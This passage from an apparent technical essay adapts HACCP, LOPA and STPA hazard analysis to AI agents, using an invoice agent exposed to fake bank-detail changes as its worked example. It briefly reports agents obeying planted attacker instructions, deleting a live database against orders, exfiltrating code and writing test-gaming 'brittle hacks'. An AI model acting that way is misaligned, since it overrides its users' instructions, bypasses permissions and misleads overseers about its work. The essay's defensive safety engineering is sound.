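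**Destroyed records.** The company keeps every version of the supplier records and the ledger in backups that the agent cannot delete. One developer in *The Perils of Agency* described the aim as ensuring that "whatever the agent does can be undone". The company has to keep each backup for longer than it takes to notice a loss, so 30 days is too short if the accounts department checks the ledger every three months.

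Versioned backups can restore the timber supplier's old account number, but they cannot recover the $18,400. Step 4 therefore needs only a prerequisite against the hazard that backups can reverse, but it needs a critical control point against the unrecoverable payment.

The liverwurst outbreak shows the danger of leaving a serious hazard to a prerequisite that nobody manages. Each week, an employee should use the agent's login to try to open an unrelated supplier's file and confirm that the system refuses access. Each quarter, someone should delete a test ledger and restore it from the backup. Neither test needs the full set of CCP procedures, but if one fails, staff should check what went wrong while the protection was down, as they would after a failed oven reading.

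### Testing the phone call with LOPA

The seven steps produced two critical control points (CCPs), but the decision tree doesn't show whether one phone call is enough protection, so the team uses layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The team assumes that 20 false change requests arrive each year and that the agent accepts one in five. Each accepted request costs the company one payment unless something stops it. The call has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, the value usually assigned to a human check. The company will tolerate one such loss every 20 years, or 0.05 a year.

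With the call alone, the expected number of losses is

20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4 per year

or one every two and a half years. That is eight times more than the company tolerates, so it needs another layer.

The team adds a release hold, which delays the first payment to a changed account until a second employee has confirmed the change with the contact named in the supplier's signed contract. An ordinary approver relies on the account number in the record, but the hold relies on the date of the change and on the contract, neither of which a false email alters. The team gives the hold a PFD of 0.1 as well.

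| Stage | Factor | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| False requests arrive | – | 20 |
| The agent accepts the request | 0.2 | 4 |
| The call fails to expose it | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The release hold fails to expose it | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The result is 0.04 losses a year, or one every 25 years, which meets the target. This estimate depends on the call and the hold failing independently, and it would be too low if one weakness could defeat both.

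The answer to question 3 stands even though the hold is a later step that acts against the fraud. The hold alone would also leave 0.4 losses a year, so it cannot replace the call. Neither measure reaches the acceptable level without the other, and Codex makes both steps CCPs when their measures work in combination. The release is already a CCP for wrong amounts, so the total remains two, and the hold becomes one of the limits at the release.

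Moving both confirmations to the release would be a worse plan, even though the product in LOPA would be the same because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The false account would stay in the record until the next invoice, and other software or staff might use it in the meantime for a refund or an urgent manual payment. The call prevents this by keeping the false account out of the record.

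All of these inputs are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the company replaced the agent's model and the new one accepted every false request, the expected losses would rise from 0.04 to 0.2 a year, or one every five years, even with the same call and hold. The company should therefore count the false requests it receives and how many the agent accepts, and repeat the count with test emails before it changes the model. The comparison between arrangements depends less on these guesses than the totals do. A hold that works nine times in ten cuts the losses by a factor of ten, whether the company receives 20 false requests or 200.

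### The control table

For each CCP, the plan now needs limits, monitoring, corrective action, verification and records. The figures of 90 days, 30 days and 1% are starting points that the company would have to justify with its own data.

| | CCP 1: change to bank details (step 4) | CCP 2: release of the payment (step 6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Payment to a fraudulent account | Wrong amount; any fraudulent account that passed CCP 1 |
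| **Critical limit** | An employee has called a number that has been on file for at least 90 days, and the supplier has read out the new account number correctly | The payment is no more than 1% above the unpaid value of goods received on the order; nobody has paid this invoice before; if the account changed in the last 30 days or has not yet received a payment, a second employee has confirmed it with the contract contact |
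| **Monitoring** | The record system checks every change for a logged call before saving it | The payment system applies the rule to every instruction |
| **Corrective action** | Restore the old details, freeze payments to the new account, ask the bank to recall anything already sent, and find out how the change got through | Block the payment and have a person compare the invoice with the order; if a bad payment has gone out, recover it and review every payment since the rule last passed a test |
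| **Verification** | Send false change requests at unannounced times; each month, a different employee calls back five suppliers whose details changed | Each working day, submit test payments that the rule should block; each month, compare the accounts with suppliers' statements |
| **Record** | Caller, time, number used, person who answered, old and new details | Payment, order, result and version of the rule, any override and who made it |

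The 90-day limit guards against a thief who emails once to change the supplier's phone number and again a week later to change the bank account. Asking the supplier to read out the account number is safer than reading it to them, because a busy person may say yes to whatever the caller reads.

Software monitors both points, so it covers every change and every payment. A person still makes the phone call, though, and the software can confirm only that someone logged it. An employee could therefore meet the limit by logging a call that never happened. The monthly calls by a different employee are meant to catch this, and the unannounced test requests show whether callers notice a fraudulent request.

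Those tests also provide evidence for the assumed PFD, though slowly. If callers missed one false request in ten, they would still have about a 28% chance of catching 12 in a row. It takes 29 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. A company that sent one test a month would need almost two and a half years to support the PFD it initially assumed in its LOPA.

The daily test at CCP 2 limits how many payments the company has to review after a fault, just as frequent readings limit how many beef patties are in doubt. If the company tested the release rule weekly and found it switched off, it might have to review all of that week's roughly 230 payments, compared with about 48 under a daily test.

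### Compared with approving every irreversible action

Guides such as *Governance Best Practices* and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offer versions of the usual advice that a person should approve irreversible or high-impact actions. That advice would have produced a different plan for this agent. A person would approve step 6, but the update to the supplier record would proceed automatically because anyone can reverse it from a backup.

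To compare the two plans, suppose that each approval takes one minute, the company handles 200 genuine changes of bank details a year, and each call or contract confirmation takes ten minutes. Suppose also that the release rule sends 5% of invoices to a person, who spends five minutes on each.

| | Approve every payment | Two CCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks a year | 12,000 approvals | About 400 confirmations and 600 blocked payments |
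| Staff time a year, without tests | 200 hours | About 117 hours |
| Payments to fraudulent accounts a year | 4 | 0.04 |

The estimate of four losses assumes that the approver has only the corrupted record to rely on. If an unusually suspicious approver stopped one in ten, 3.6 losses would remain on average. The plan with two CCPs prevents more losses with less work because people spend their time on the few events that can introduce a false account.

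HACCP's advantage is smaller than the comparison suggests. A company that approves every payment could add a warning to the screen, such as "bank details changed four days ago", and require approvers to confirm the change before continuing. Its approval step would then include the release hold, which would remove most of the difference. Approvers can also compare the amount with the order, so the usual advice handles wrong amounts reasonably well, though it takes a lot of their time.

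Some versions of the advice would also put a checkpoint at step 4. IMDA's triggers for approval include edits to sensitive data, and a company could decide that bank details qualify. The approver would then be in the right place but might see only a polite email and a completed form, and have nothing to check them against. The HACCP plan also specifies what the approver must find out and from whom. Developers already do something similar when they stop a risky path at what *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* calls a "critical transition point", such as access to sensitive data or a privileged action. The decision tree adds a test of whether that point is the right one for a particular hazard.

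Doshi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion using STPA. They sort tool calls into those that software blocks, requires, allows, or refers to the user, and they reserve the last group for decisions that could lead to a real loss. In the invoice plan, most payments fall into the "allow" group because the release rule has already compared them with an order.

### Letting a language model draft the analysis

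Filling in 42 combinations of guide word and step is tedious, so the team may want to give the job to a language model. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The researchers say they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

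A long list of hazards can still be a poor one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant drawing and compared their HAZOP worksheets with an expert's. Every model scored above 86% for similarity, yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets share a format and vocabulary, so a draft can resemble an expert's work even when most of its scenarios are wrong. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. For the invoice agent, a model might propose a reminder to check bank details carefully instead of a record system that blocks changes to them.

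Models seem to be worse at judging how serious a hazard is than at describing it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 cases from the car industry, all involving the same malfunction, a car that drives forward when it should not. The models had to describe what could happen, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety level.

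The models nearly always identified the people at risk. They often left out details that affect the danger, such as a downhill road, and none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for the chain of events leading to the accident. The best score for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights each level equally. A short set of hand-written rules did better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

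The direction of the errors matters more than the score, because wrongly deciding that a hazard needs no safety level is like dropping a significant hazard during a HACCP hazard analysis. The models did this in 14.9% of the cases where engineers had assigned a level, and in 41.0% when Wu and colleagues told them to reason step by step before answering. The test covered only one malfunction in cars, but it is a reason for people to review the hazards that a model rejects as well as those it keeps.

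Tests on food safety plans are smaller and less formal, but they point the same way. In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Verburg-Hamlett gave a pest control programme written by GPT-4o an average grade of 86.1%, even though it placed poison bait stations along the inside walls of the factory, where only live traps belong. In an informal trial by the trade magazine Food in Canada, AI tools gave generic answers at the decision-tree stage, and the magazine recommends them only for getting a plan started. *Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* (Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's opinions about HACCP with those of 90 professionals, but did not test any plans. The model rated both the obstacles to HACCP and the readiness for digital tools higher than the professionals did.

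The choice of model makes a large difference. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that drafts STPA analyses and had it analyse its own design. Of the 29 safety principles that they thought a good analysis should produce, a pair of stronger models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15. The scoring searched for key phrases, so it measured whether a draft mentioned a principle, not the quality of the reasoning. Most of the published tests used models that developers have since replaced, and current ones may do better. The company can test a current model by giving it the invoice workflow without hinting at fraud. If the model puts the only check at the release of the payment, it has made the mistake that the plan is meant to prevent.

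Tetteh and colleagues also use software to keep a draft complete. It creates an empty slot for every combination of action and error type, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The invoice team could do the same with its 42 combinations. Someone could then challenge an explanation such as "not applicable, the approver will notice."

Even a good AI draft may weaken the review that follows. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that people who begin with an AI's analysis look mainly for the kinds of hazard it lists, and doubt their own findings when the AI did not mention them. Siddique estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft and the rest looking for what it missed. That figure is a guess and the argument is theoretical, though it draws on experiments about how people defer to automated advice. The people who know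 the invoices, the suppliers and the payment system should still write their own list of hazards first and then ask the model what they have left out, because doing so takes little extra work.

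## Whether the steps and hazards can be listed before the run

The plan for the invoice agent borrows its methods from food factories and chemical plants. The case for borrowing them rests on four premises:

1. People can list the steps and the hazards before the run.
2. A measurable limit separates safe operation from unsafe operation.
3. The checks work reliably and fail separately.
4. The hazard does not react to the check.

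Frozen beef patties satisfy all four conditions fairly well. Every patty goes through the oven, the plant's operators know what temperature kills the bacteria, the thermometer and the belt-speed sensor rarely break at the same time, and *Salmonella* cannot act to avoid the oven. An agent might fail any of these conditions. Listing the steps and hazards comes first because the rest of a HACCP analysis depends on it.

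### Three kinds of workflow

How much a team can list before the run depends on how much the agent decides for itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as software that plans, acts with a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software that calls a language model without this loop is not an agent by this definition, though it may do the same job.

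HACCP needs little change for a fixed pipeline, which has no loop. Suppose ordinary software opens each invoice, sends the attachment to a model, receives the payee and the amount, and then does the matching and the payment itself. The flow diagram can show every step in the order it will happen on every run. The model may still misread an invoice, but the team knows where that can happen and can treat the model like any other machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

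The invoice agent runs in a loop but has a fixed list of tools. A diagram can show each tool, what it reads and what it changes, but not the order in which the agent will use them. With ten tools and ten calls, there are ten billion (10^10) possible sequences. The agent will never produce most of them, but no team can search them all for the dangerous ones. The team can instead draw the routes that the agent has taken so far. *GraphACM* (2026) describes a way to do this. Software runs the same task several times, merges equivalent situations into one point on a graph, and draws each action as an arrow. The graph shows where the runs pass through the same situation and where they diverge. It covers only past runs, so the next run may include a step that is not on it.

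An open-ended agent has a browser, a command line and perhaps the power to start sub-agents. It can write new programs on the command line and use them as tools, so even its tools can't all be listed before the run. A diagram can still show which credentials the agent holds, which systems accept them, and who gave it the task, but it cannot show the steps in any useful detail. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can assure a deterministic agent by examining every action it would take in every state, but that this does not work for an agent that makes up its plan as it goes.

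### How much runs differ

The best evidence on agents with a closed list of tools comes from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

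The models mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. The details they entered into the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, at 0.69. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", made the runs less alike. Ten runs of one task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences on average, depending on the model. A team could easily draw two or three routes. But most of these tasks needed only a few tool calls, and developers have since replaced the models.

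Yagubyan calls the variation in details harmless because it did not predict whether a run succeeded. That is plausible for search terms, but the details the invoice agent enters into its tools include the account number and the amount. A run can call the right tools in the right order and still pay a thief, and a diagram of the sequence would not show the error.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. One set simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent uses a fixed set of tools to change bookings and issue refunds. The other consists of open-ended questions that the agent answers with a web browser, files and code. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, even with the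 models' randomness setting turned to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the open-ended ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the customer service tasks make consistent behaviour easier because they are more structured, though the two sets also differ in other ways. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways. A better model therefore won't necessarily make an agent's route easier to draw.

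The newest figures for open-ended work come from *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks in large, unfamiliar codebases during the first ten days of October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one run on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only nine. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. A successful trial run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed. The number of steps also varied widely. The median run took 33 steps with GPT-6 Astra and 166 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The middle half of Claude Opus 5.5's runs ranged from 128 to 205 steps, partly because the tasks differed in size.

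The averages were much steadier than the individual runs, with a margin of error from run-to-run variation of less than two points out of 100 for every model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most variable runs on individual tasks but the steadiest average, because its good and bad runs cancelled out. This matters for the choice of method because a flow diagram has to be right about the individual run, while LOPA needs only a frequency. A company may be unable to predict how its agent will handle the next invoice but still be able to measure how often it accepts a false change of bank details, as long as the model and the mix of invoices stay the same.

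### Catalogues of what goes wrong

If the steps vary too much to list, the hazards might still be few enough. Several groups have sorted agent failures into types. MAST, an early catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, has 14 types in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten types that also apply to a single agent. Four concern reasoning, such as overlooking information from earlier in the run. Three concern workflow, such as repeating steps or stopping too soon, and three concern actions, such as choosing a tool that contradicts the agent's own reasoning.

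A team can use such a list as it would use guide words. Applying "stops too soon" to the supplier record, for example, suggests that the agent might enter the new account number and end the run before it flags the change for a phone call. But HACCP needs specific hazards with their causes, and a general list does not supply them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that someone who knows a system's design still cannot tell from MAST which of the 14 failures to expect.

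Past runs are also hard to learn from. Bi and colleagues planted failures in logs of successful runs and asked models to identify them. The best model working alone, GPT-5.1, was right 18% of the time. Their tool, which first converts the log into a graph of linked steps, scored between 28% and 54% on the planted failures. Newer models may well do better, but a company that builds its list of hazards from automated readings of old logs should expect some wrong entries.

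The catalogues are incomplete too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only discussions between agents that ended in a wrong answer, and warns that planning, chains of tools, memory and shared files may add other types of failure.

Collections of real incidents give a rough idea of how much is still missing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents into classes by setting and root cause. The largest class, coding agents that obeyed instructions planted by an attacker, has 27 incidents, and 14 classes have only one. Statisticians have a simple rule, the Good–Turing estimate, for the chance that the next case will belong to a class nobody has seen yet:

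classes seen exactly once / total cases = 14 / 199 ≈ 7%

By this estimate, about one new incident in 14 would be of a new kind. The rule assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, and here they may not. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Some of the increase probably reflects wider use of agents and better reporting. Even so, a hazard list written at the end of 2025 would have drawn on very few incidents without an attacker, which became the larger group in 2026.

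### Checks at boundaries

The main way to handle these gaps is to put the check at a boundary that every route must cross. A dairy can accept milk from any farm by any road if all of it goes through the pasteuriser. Similarly, an agent may try to pay on its eighth call or its twenty-seventh, directly or through a sub-agent, but no money moves until the bank accepts an instruction that carries the company's credential. If the payment system checks every instruction, the team doesn't need to know the route. The invoice plan already works this way for changes to bank details.

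Other boundaries include the permission to write to a database and the server that sends email outside the company. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. A login without permission to delete would have prevented this whatever steps the agent took, so nobody needed to predict them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which includes the case among its 487 records, describes agent failures as a combination of the model's behaviour with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. An owner can list the credentials, tools and authority in advance even if the behaviour is unpredictable.

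Missing boundaries are common in recorded incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* attributes 27 of its 199 incidents to unchecked authority, meaning the agent took a high-impact action that would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions in a human process. In one, coding agents published internal screenshots in public code repositories under employees' accounts. The repositories could not apply stricter rules to the agents because the agents appeared to be the employees. A system can treat an agent differently from a person only if the agent has its own credential.

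A boundary works only if the company knows every way across it. This is manageable when the agent has a closed list of tools. But an agent with a command line may find a password in a configuration file, and an agent with a browser may inherit a session already logged in to the bank. There are far fewer credentials to list than possible routes, but missing one does the same damage as leaving a step out of a flow diagram.

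The check also needs the right information at that point. In the timber example, the approver at the payment boundary would let the false payment through, so the team needed an earlier boundary at the change to the supplier record. Boundaries therefore reduce what the team has to list, but the team still needs a hazard analysis.

The company does not control every boundary. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for agents that deal with other agents. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In a shared marketplace, several organisations agree on rules, and none can change the system alone. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. The company controls less in each successive setting. If the invoice agent negotiated prices with suppliers' agents on a marketplace, the company could still protect its own bank credential, but the marketplace's rules would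 determine who may join and what the logs record.

### Harm from many permitted actions

A boundary check usually tests one action at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over many small actions. The rule for releasing payments allows up to 1% more than the value of the goods received. Suppose the average invoice is $5,000 and the agent starts to accept a 0.9% handling charge that the suppliers' contracts do not allow. Each payment is then $45 too high on average but still passes the check. Over a year's 12,000 invoices, the company loses $540,000 and the check records no deviations.

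To fix this, the payment system could add up all the small excesses and stop when the month's total passes $5,000. At $45 each, the 112th invoice would trigger the limit. With about 48 invoices per working day, that would happen on the third working day of the month.

The same remedy suits agents that get stuck. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems that involved runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. An agent in a runaway loop may have permission for every call it makes, but a cap on calls or spending per run limits the damage whatever the cause.

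A running total works only if the harm comes in units that software can add up. Bellay and colleagues describe a harder case, in which several harmless actions of different kinds combine into something forbidden. Suppose the agent tells a timber supplier, in three separate emails, that stocks are low, that another supplier has stopped delivering, and that the company needs timber by Friday. None of these facts is confidential, but the supplier can infer from them together that it can raise its price. A counter on the email server would count three ordinary messages. The fixed template in the invoice plan prevents this by leaving no room for such remarks, but it also makes the agent less useful. An agent that must write freely needs a reviewer, human or automated, who reads the whole correspondence.

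The same gap appears in software development. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed how an AI company might use a coding agent internally. They note that code reviewers judge each change separately, not the combined effect of the changes. A reviewer may reasonably approve each of 100 small exceptions to the security rules, after which the rules no longer protect much. Checking the hundredth exception more carefully would not help. Somebody has to compare the current rules with what the company originally decided, for instance every three months.

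### When the model changes

HACCP and process hazard analysis both call for a new review after an important change to the process. For an agent, such changes include a new model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool. The extra tool is the most obvious case because it may give the agent a new way across a boundary. Even a rewritten prompt can matter, as Rabanser and colleagues found that merely rephrasing an instruction affected how well many models performed.

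When a company replaces an agent's model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the people and software monitoring it are still adjusted to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues call this a model swap discontinuity. Step counts from Vrdoljak and colleagues illustrate the problem. Suppose a company uses GPT-6 Astra and sets an alarm for any run longer than 100 steps. The middle half of that model's runs took between 26 and 44 steps, so the alarm would seldom sound. If the company switched to Claude Opus 5.5 for the same tasks, more than three quarters of runs would set off the alarm, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

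Revalidation takes less work when the checks are outside the agent. The payment rule does the same arithmetic whichever model prepared the payment, and the employee who calls the supplier follows the same procedure. The company mainly has to remeasure how often the agent makes the mistakes these checks are meant to catch. If 299 test invoices in a row go through without a particular error, the company can be 95% confident that the error affects fewer than 1% of such invoices, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If the agent accepts 20% of false emails, a test with 100 of them would estimate that share to within about eight percentage points.

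That makes about 400 tests for each new model. If a person spends two minutes on each result and the company changes models four times a year, revalidation takes about 53 hours a year. The two checkpoints in the invoice plan take 117 hours, so revalidation would increase the total by nearly half. Software can reduce this by comparing each payment with the known right answer and leaving only the mismatches for people to review.

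Open-ended agents take far more machine time to test. In the programming tests, a run with Claude Opus 5.5 typically took 80 minutes, so five runs of 100 tasks would take roughly 670 machine hours. To show with 95% confidence that a rare hazard occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 runs without the hazard, or 40,000 machine hours at that pace, and would have to repeat them for the next model a few months later. Few companies will do this. For a rare and severe hazard, they would do better to rely on a boundary that holds whatever the model does, and to test that boundary.

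Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing an agent again at intervals, even if nobody has changed it or its model, because the databases, file formats and other services around it change.

### Looking for unsafe commands instead of steps

STPA, the method behind the published study of the calendar agent, is the main alternative to HACCP and HAZOP here because it needs no fixed sequence of steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which system states could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. For the invoice agent, the finance manager instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the payment system, and logs and bank statements provide feedback. The diagram is the same whether the agent makes ten calls or thirty.

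Next, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to a command the finance manager might give to freeze payments to an account.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | A supplier reports a missing payment, but the new account stays open |
| Someone gives the command and it causes harm | The manager freezes a genuine supplier's account, and the supplier stops delivering |
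| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The freeze takes effect after the bank has sent the money |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The manager lifts the freeze before anyone has checked the account |

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. It can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for the method, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors produced false signals when its legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had told the programmers that the software should ignore the signals. The software therefore registered a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

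*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an imaginary AI company whose research agent might send secret code outside the company. One unsafe action was shutting the agent down too late. In that scenario, the security team notices the attempt but lets the agent continue because the company wants to finish an urgent project and the team lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown.

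Carlucci and colleagues also identified the hazard of a stop command arriving too late, because the decision has to pass through several people or the alert is waiting in a queue. They mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 took about two steps a minute in the programming tests, and at that speed an agent would take about 60 more steps before anyone saw the alert. HAZOP can also find delays if a team applies a guide word such as "late" to the stop command. But a team can easily leave the stop command off a diagram of the work, whereas a diagram of who controls what has to include it.

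Their other main finding came from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which studies how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. In their model, the same managers set the agent's permissions, the rules for code review and the thresholds for alarms. Over several months they grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces more code. Each decision is sensible, but together they loosen all the controls, and safeguards that were once independent gradually start to miss the same problems. A LOPA calculation could therefore be right when the company launches its agent and wrong a year later, even though no safeguard has broken. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about AI companies in general, so they show how this could happen but don't show that it has.

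STPA is also hard to apply to open-ended agents, because an agent that starts sub-agents creates new controllers during the run that analysts cannot draw beforehand. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that older methods suit systems that are mostly deterministic and do not learn, and they offer prompts to help analysts apply STPA to AI. They add that their framework does not yet fully cover systems with several agents or no single controller.

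### Whether STPA finds more than HAZOP

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that HAZOP and other traditional methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they say, only STPA found the cause of a past accident that the analysts did not know about.

Some evidence suggests that the method is useful. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight, and the account includes no HAZOP of the same service for comparison.

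There is little evidence for the comparison. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and the handbook cites only workshop presentations for its claim. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out HAZOP without trying it, arguing that it assumes well-defined parts of a process with a clear design intent. That objection is fair for an open-ended coding agent but weak for an agent with seven written steps. Mylius says other systematic methods might reach similar results. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same sources, so it is hard to credit any one list to the method.

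The claim that STPA finds everything HAZOP finds is also surprising, because in MacGregor's comparison a different method listed more causes than HAZOP but still missed some that HAZOP found. A fair test would resemble the one that used incidents from Finnish process plants. Separate teams would apply HAZOP and STPA to the same agents without knowing which incidents those agents later caused, and someone would count how many of the incidents each team had foreseen. The new incident collections contain enough cases for such a test, but nobody seems to have run one.

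Even if STPA produces a better list of hazards, it does not rank them, so the team still has to choose where to put checkpoints. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because they had no data on how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does. A company with a fixed pipeline can start from the flow diagram and may not need STPA. For the invoice agent, an STPA diagram would be a useful addition, mainly because it would prompt the team to ask who can stop the agent and how quickly. For an open-ended agent, STPA is the better starting point because there is barely a diagram of steps to work from. The team would then have to decide which commands and boundaries should have a checkpoint, and the questions about later controls in HACCP's decision tree apply to boundaries as well as steps.

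## Whether a measurable limit separates safe from unsafe actions

Once a team has chosen a step or boundary to guard, it needs a rule for what the check will allow. The beef plant's rule is a temperature and a time, backed by studies of how heat kills bacteria. The case for using HACCP on agents depends on whether companies can find similarly well-supported limits for payments, emails and code.

The two main HACCP texts differ a little on what counts as a limit. NACMCF defines a critical limit as a maximum or minimum value of something biological, chemical or physical. Codex Alimentarius accepts any "observable or measurable" criterion that separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. "The recipient is on the approved list" would meet the Codex definition but not the NACMCF one, because it is not a maximum or minimum value. The looser Codex wording suits agents better. It still requires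 the criterion to separate acceptable from unacceptable, and Codex also expects validation.

### Exact, scored and judged limits

Limits for agents come in three kinds. With an exact limit, software checks something such as an amount, a recipient or a software test result against a fixed value or list. With a scored limit, a classifier or a second model scores each action, and the company sets the highest score allowed. With a judged limit, a person decides a question such as whether an email would mislead its reader.

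| | Exact | Scored | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The payment is at most 1% above the order | A model rates the risk that an email leaks data at 0.83, and the limit is 0.7 | A reviewer decides whether an email misleads a supplier |
| **Observable or measurable?** | Yes | Yes, but the number is a model's estimate of the harm | Observable, if reviewers have written criteria |
| **Separates acceptable from unacceptable?** | Yes, for whatever the rule compares | Only on average, with some errors on both sides of the limit | As far as reviewers are right and agree |
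| **Validation** | Show that the rule covers the hazard, then test the software | Trials on cases with known answers | Trials with planted cases |

**Exact limits** come closest to an oven temperature. An engineer can show that the software applies the rule by reading the code and testing values just above and below the limit. The weak point is the link between the value and the harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that reads "1.250,00 EUR". In much of Europe that means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, but software that expects American notation might record 1.25. Lonkar wants systems to store the printed text separately from the interpreted number, so that a reviewer can see where a mistake came from.

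Arithmetic checks have a similar gap. Software can test whether an invoice's total equals the subtotal plus tax and fees, less any discount. If the figures don't match, the agent may have misread one, or the supplier may have added them up wrongly. Even when they match, the agent may have attached a correct total to the wrong supplier.

For code, the usual exact limit is that it passes its tests. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of methods for improving agent workflows, describes such tests as strong evidence but warns that a weak one can reward "brittle hacks". For example, if a currency converter has to pass three tests, an agent could write a program that recognises those three inputs and returns the expected answers. The program would meet a measurable limit even though it couldn't convert any other amount.

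**Scored limits** can hide a serious error inside a good average. A system that reads ten fields on each invoice could always get nine right and always get the bank account wrong. It would score 90%, higher than a system that reads each field correctly 85% of the time, but it would send every payment to the wrong place. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can mislead in this way, and therefore requires a separate limit for each critical field. The beef plant likewise requires the right temperature, belt speed and thickness all at once.

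The score also has to apply to what the company acts on. If a model is 99.5% sure of each digit in a 20-digit account number and its errors are independent, it has only about a 90% chance of getting all the digits right (0.995^20 ≈ 0.905).

Limits that rely on human judgment can satisfy the Codex definition, and food plants use them. NACMCF includes visual observations among the usual ways to monitor a CCP. But checking for a broken seal is easier than judging whether an email misleads. That depends on what the recipient already knows, so two careful reviewers may disagree. Lonkar distinguishes disagreements caused by a reviewer's mistake from those caused by unclear instructions or ambiguous evidence, and would label ambiguous cases as ambiguous instead of forcing an answer.

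Unclear instructions are the easiest of these to fix. The company can replace "Is this email misleading?" with narrower questions, such as whether the email promises a price or date that is not in the order, and software could answer some of them. This is much like using a thermometer instead of a test for bacteria, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Someone has to show that emails that pass the narrower questions rarely mislead people, because an email can state every price correctly and omit that the order is about to be cancelled.

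### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A scored check catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag

10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.02 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209 actions

On average, only 9.5 of the 209 flagged actions are harmful. Reviewers will see about 21 false alarms for each real one, which is likely to cause approval fatigue.

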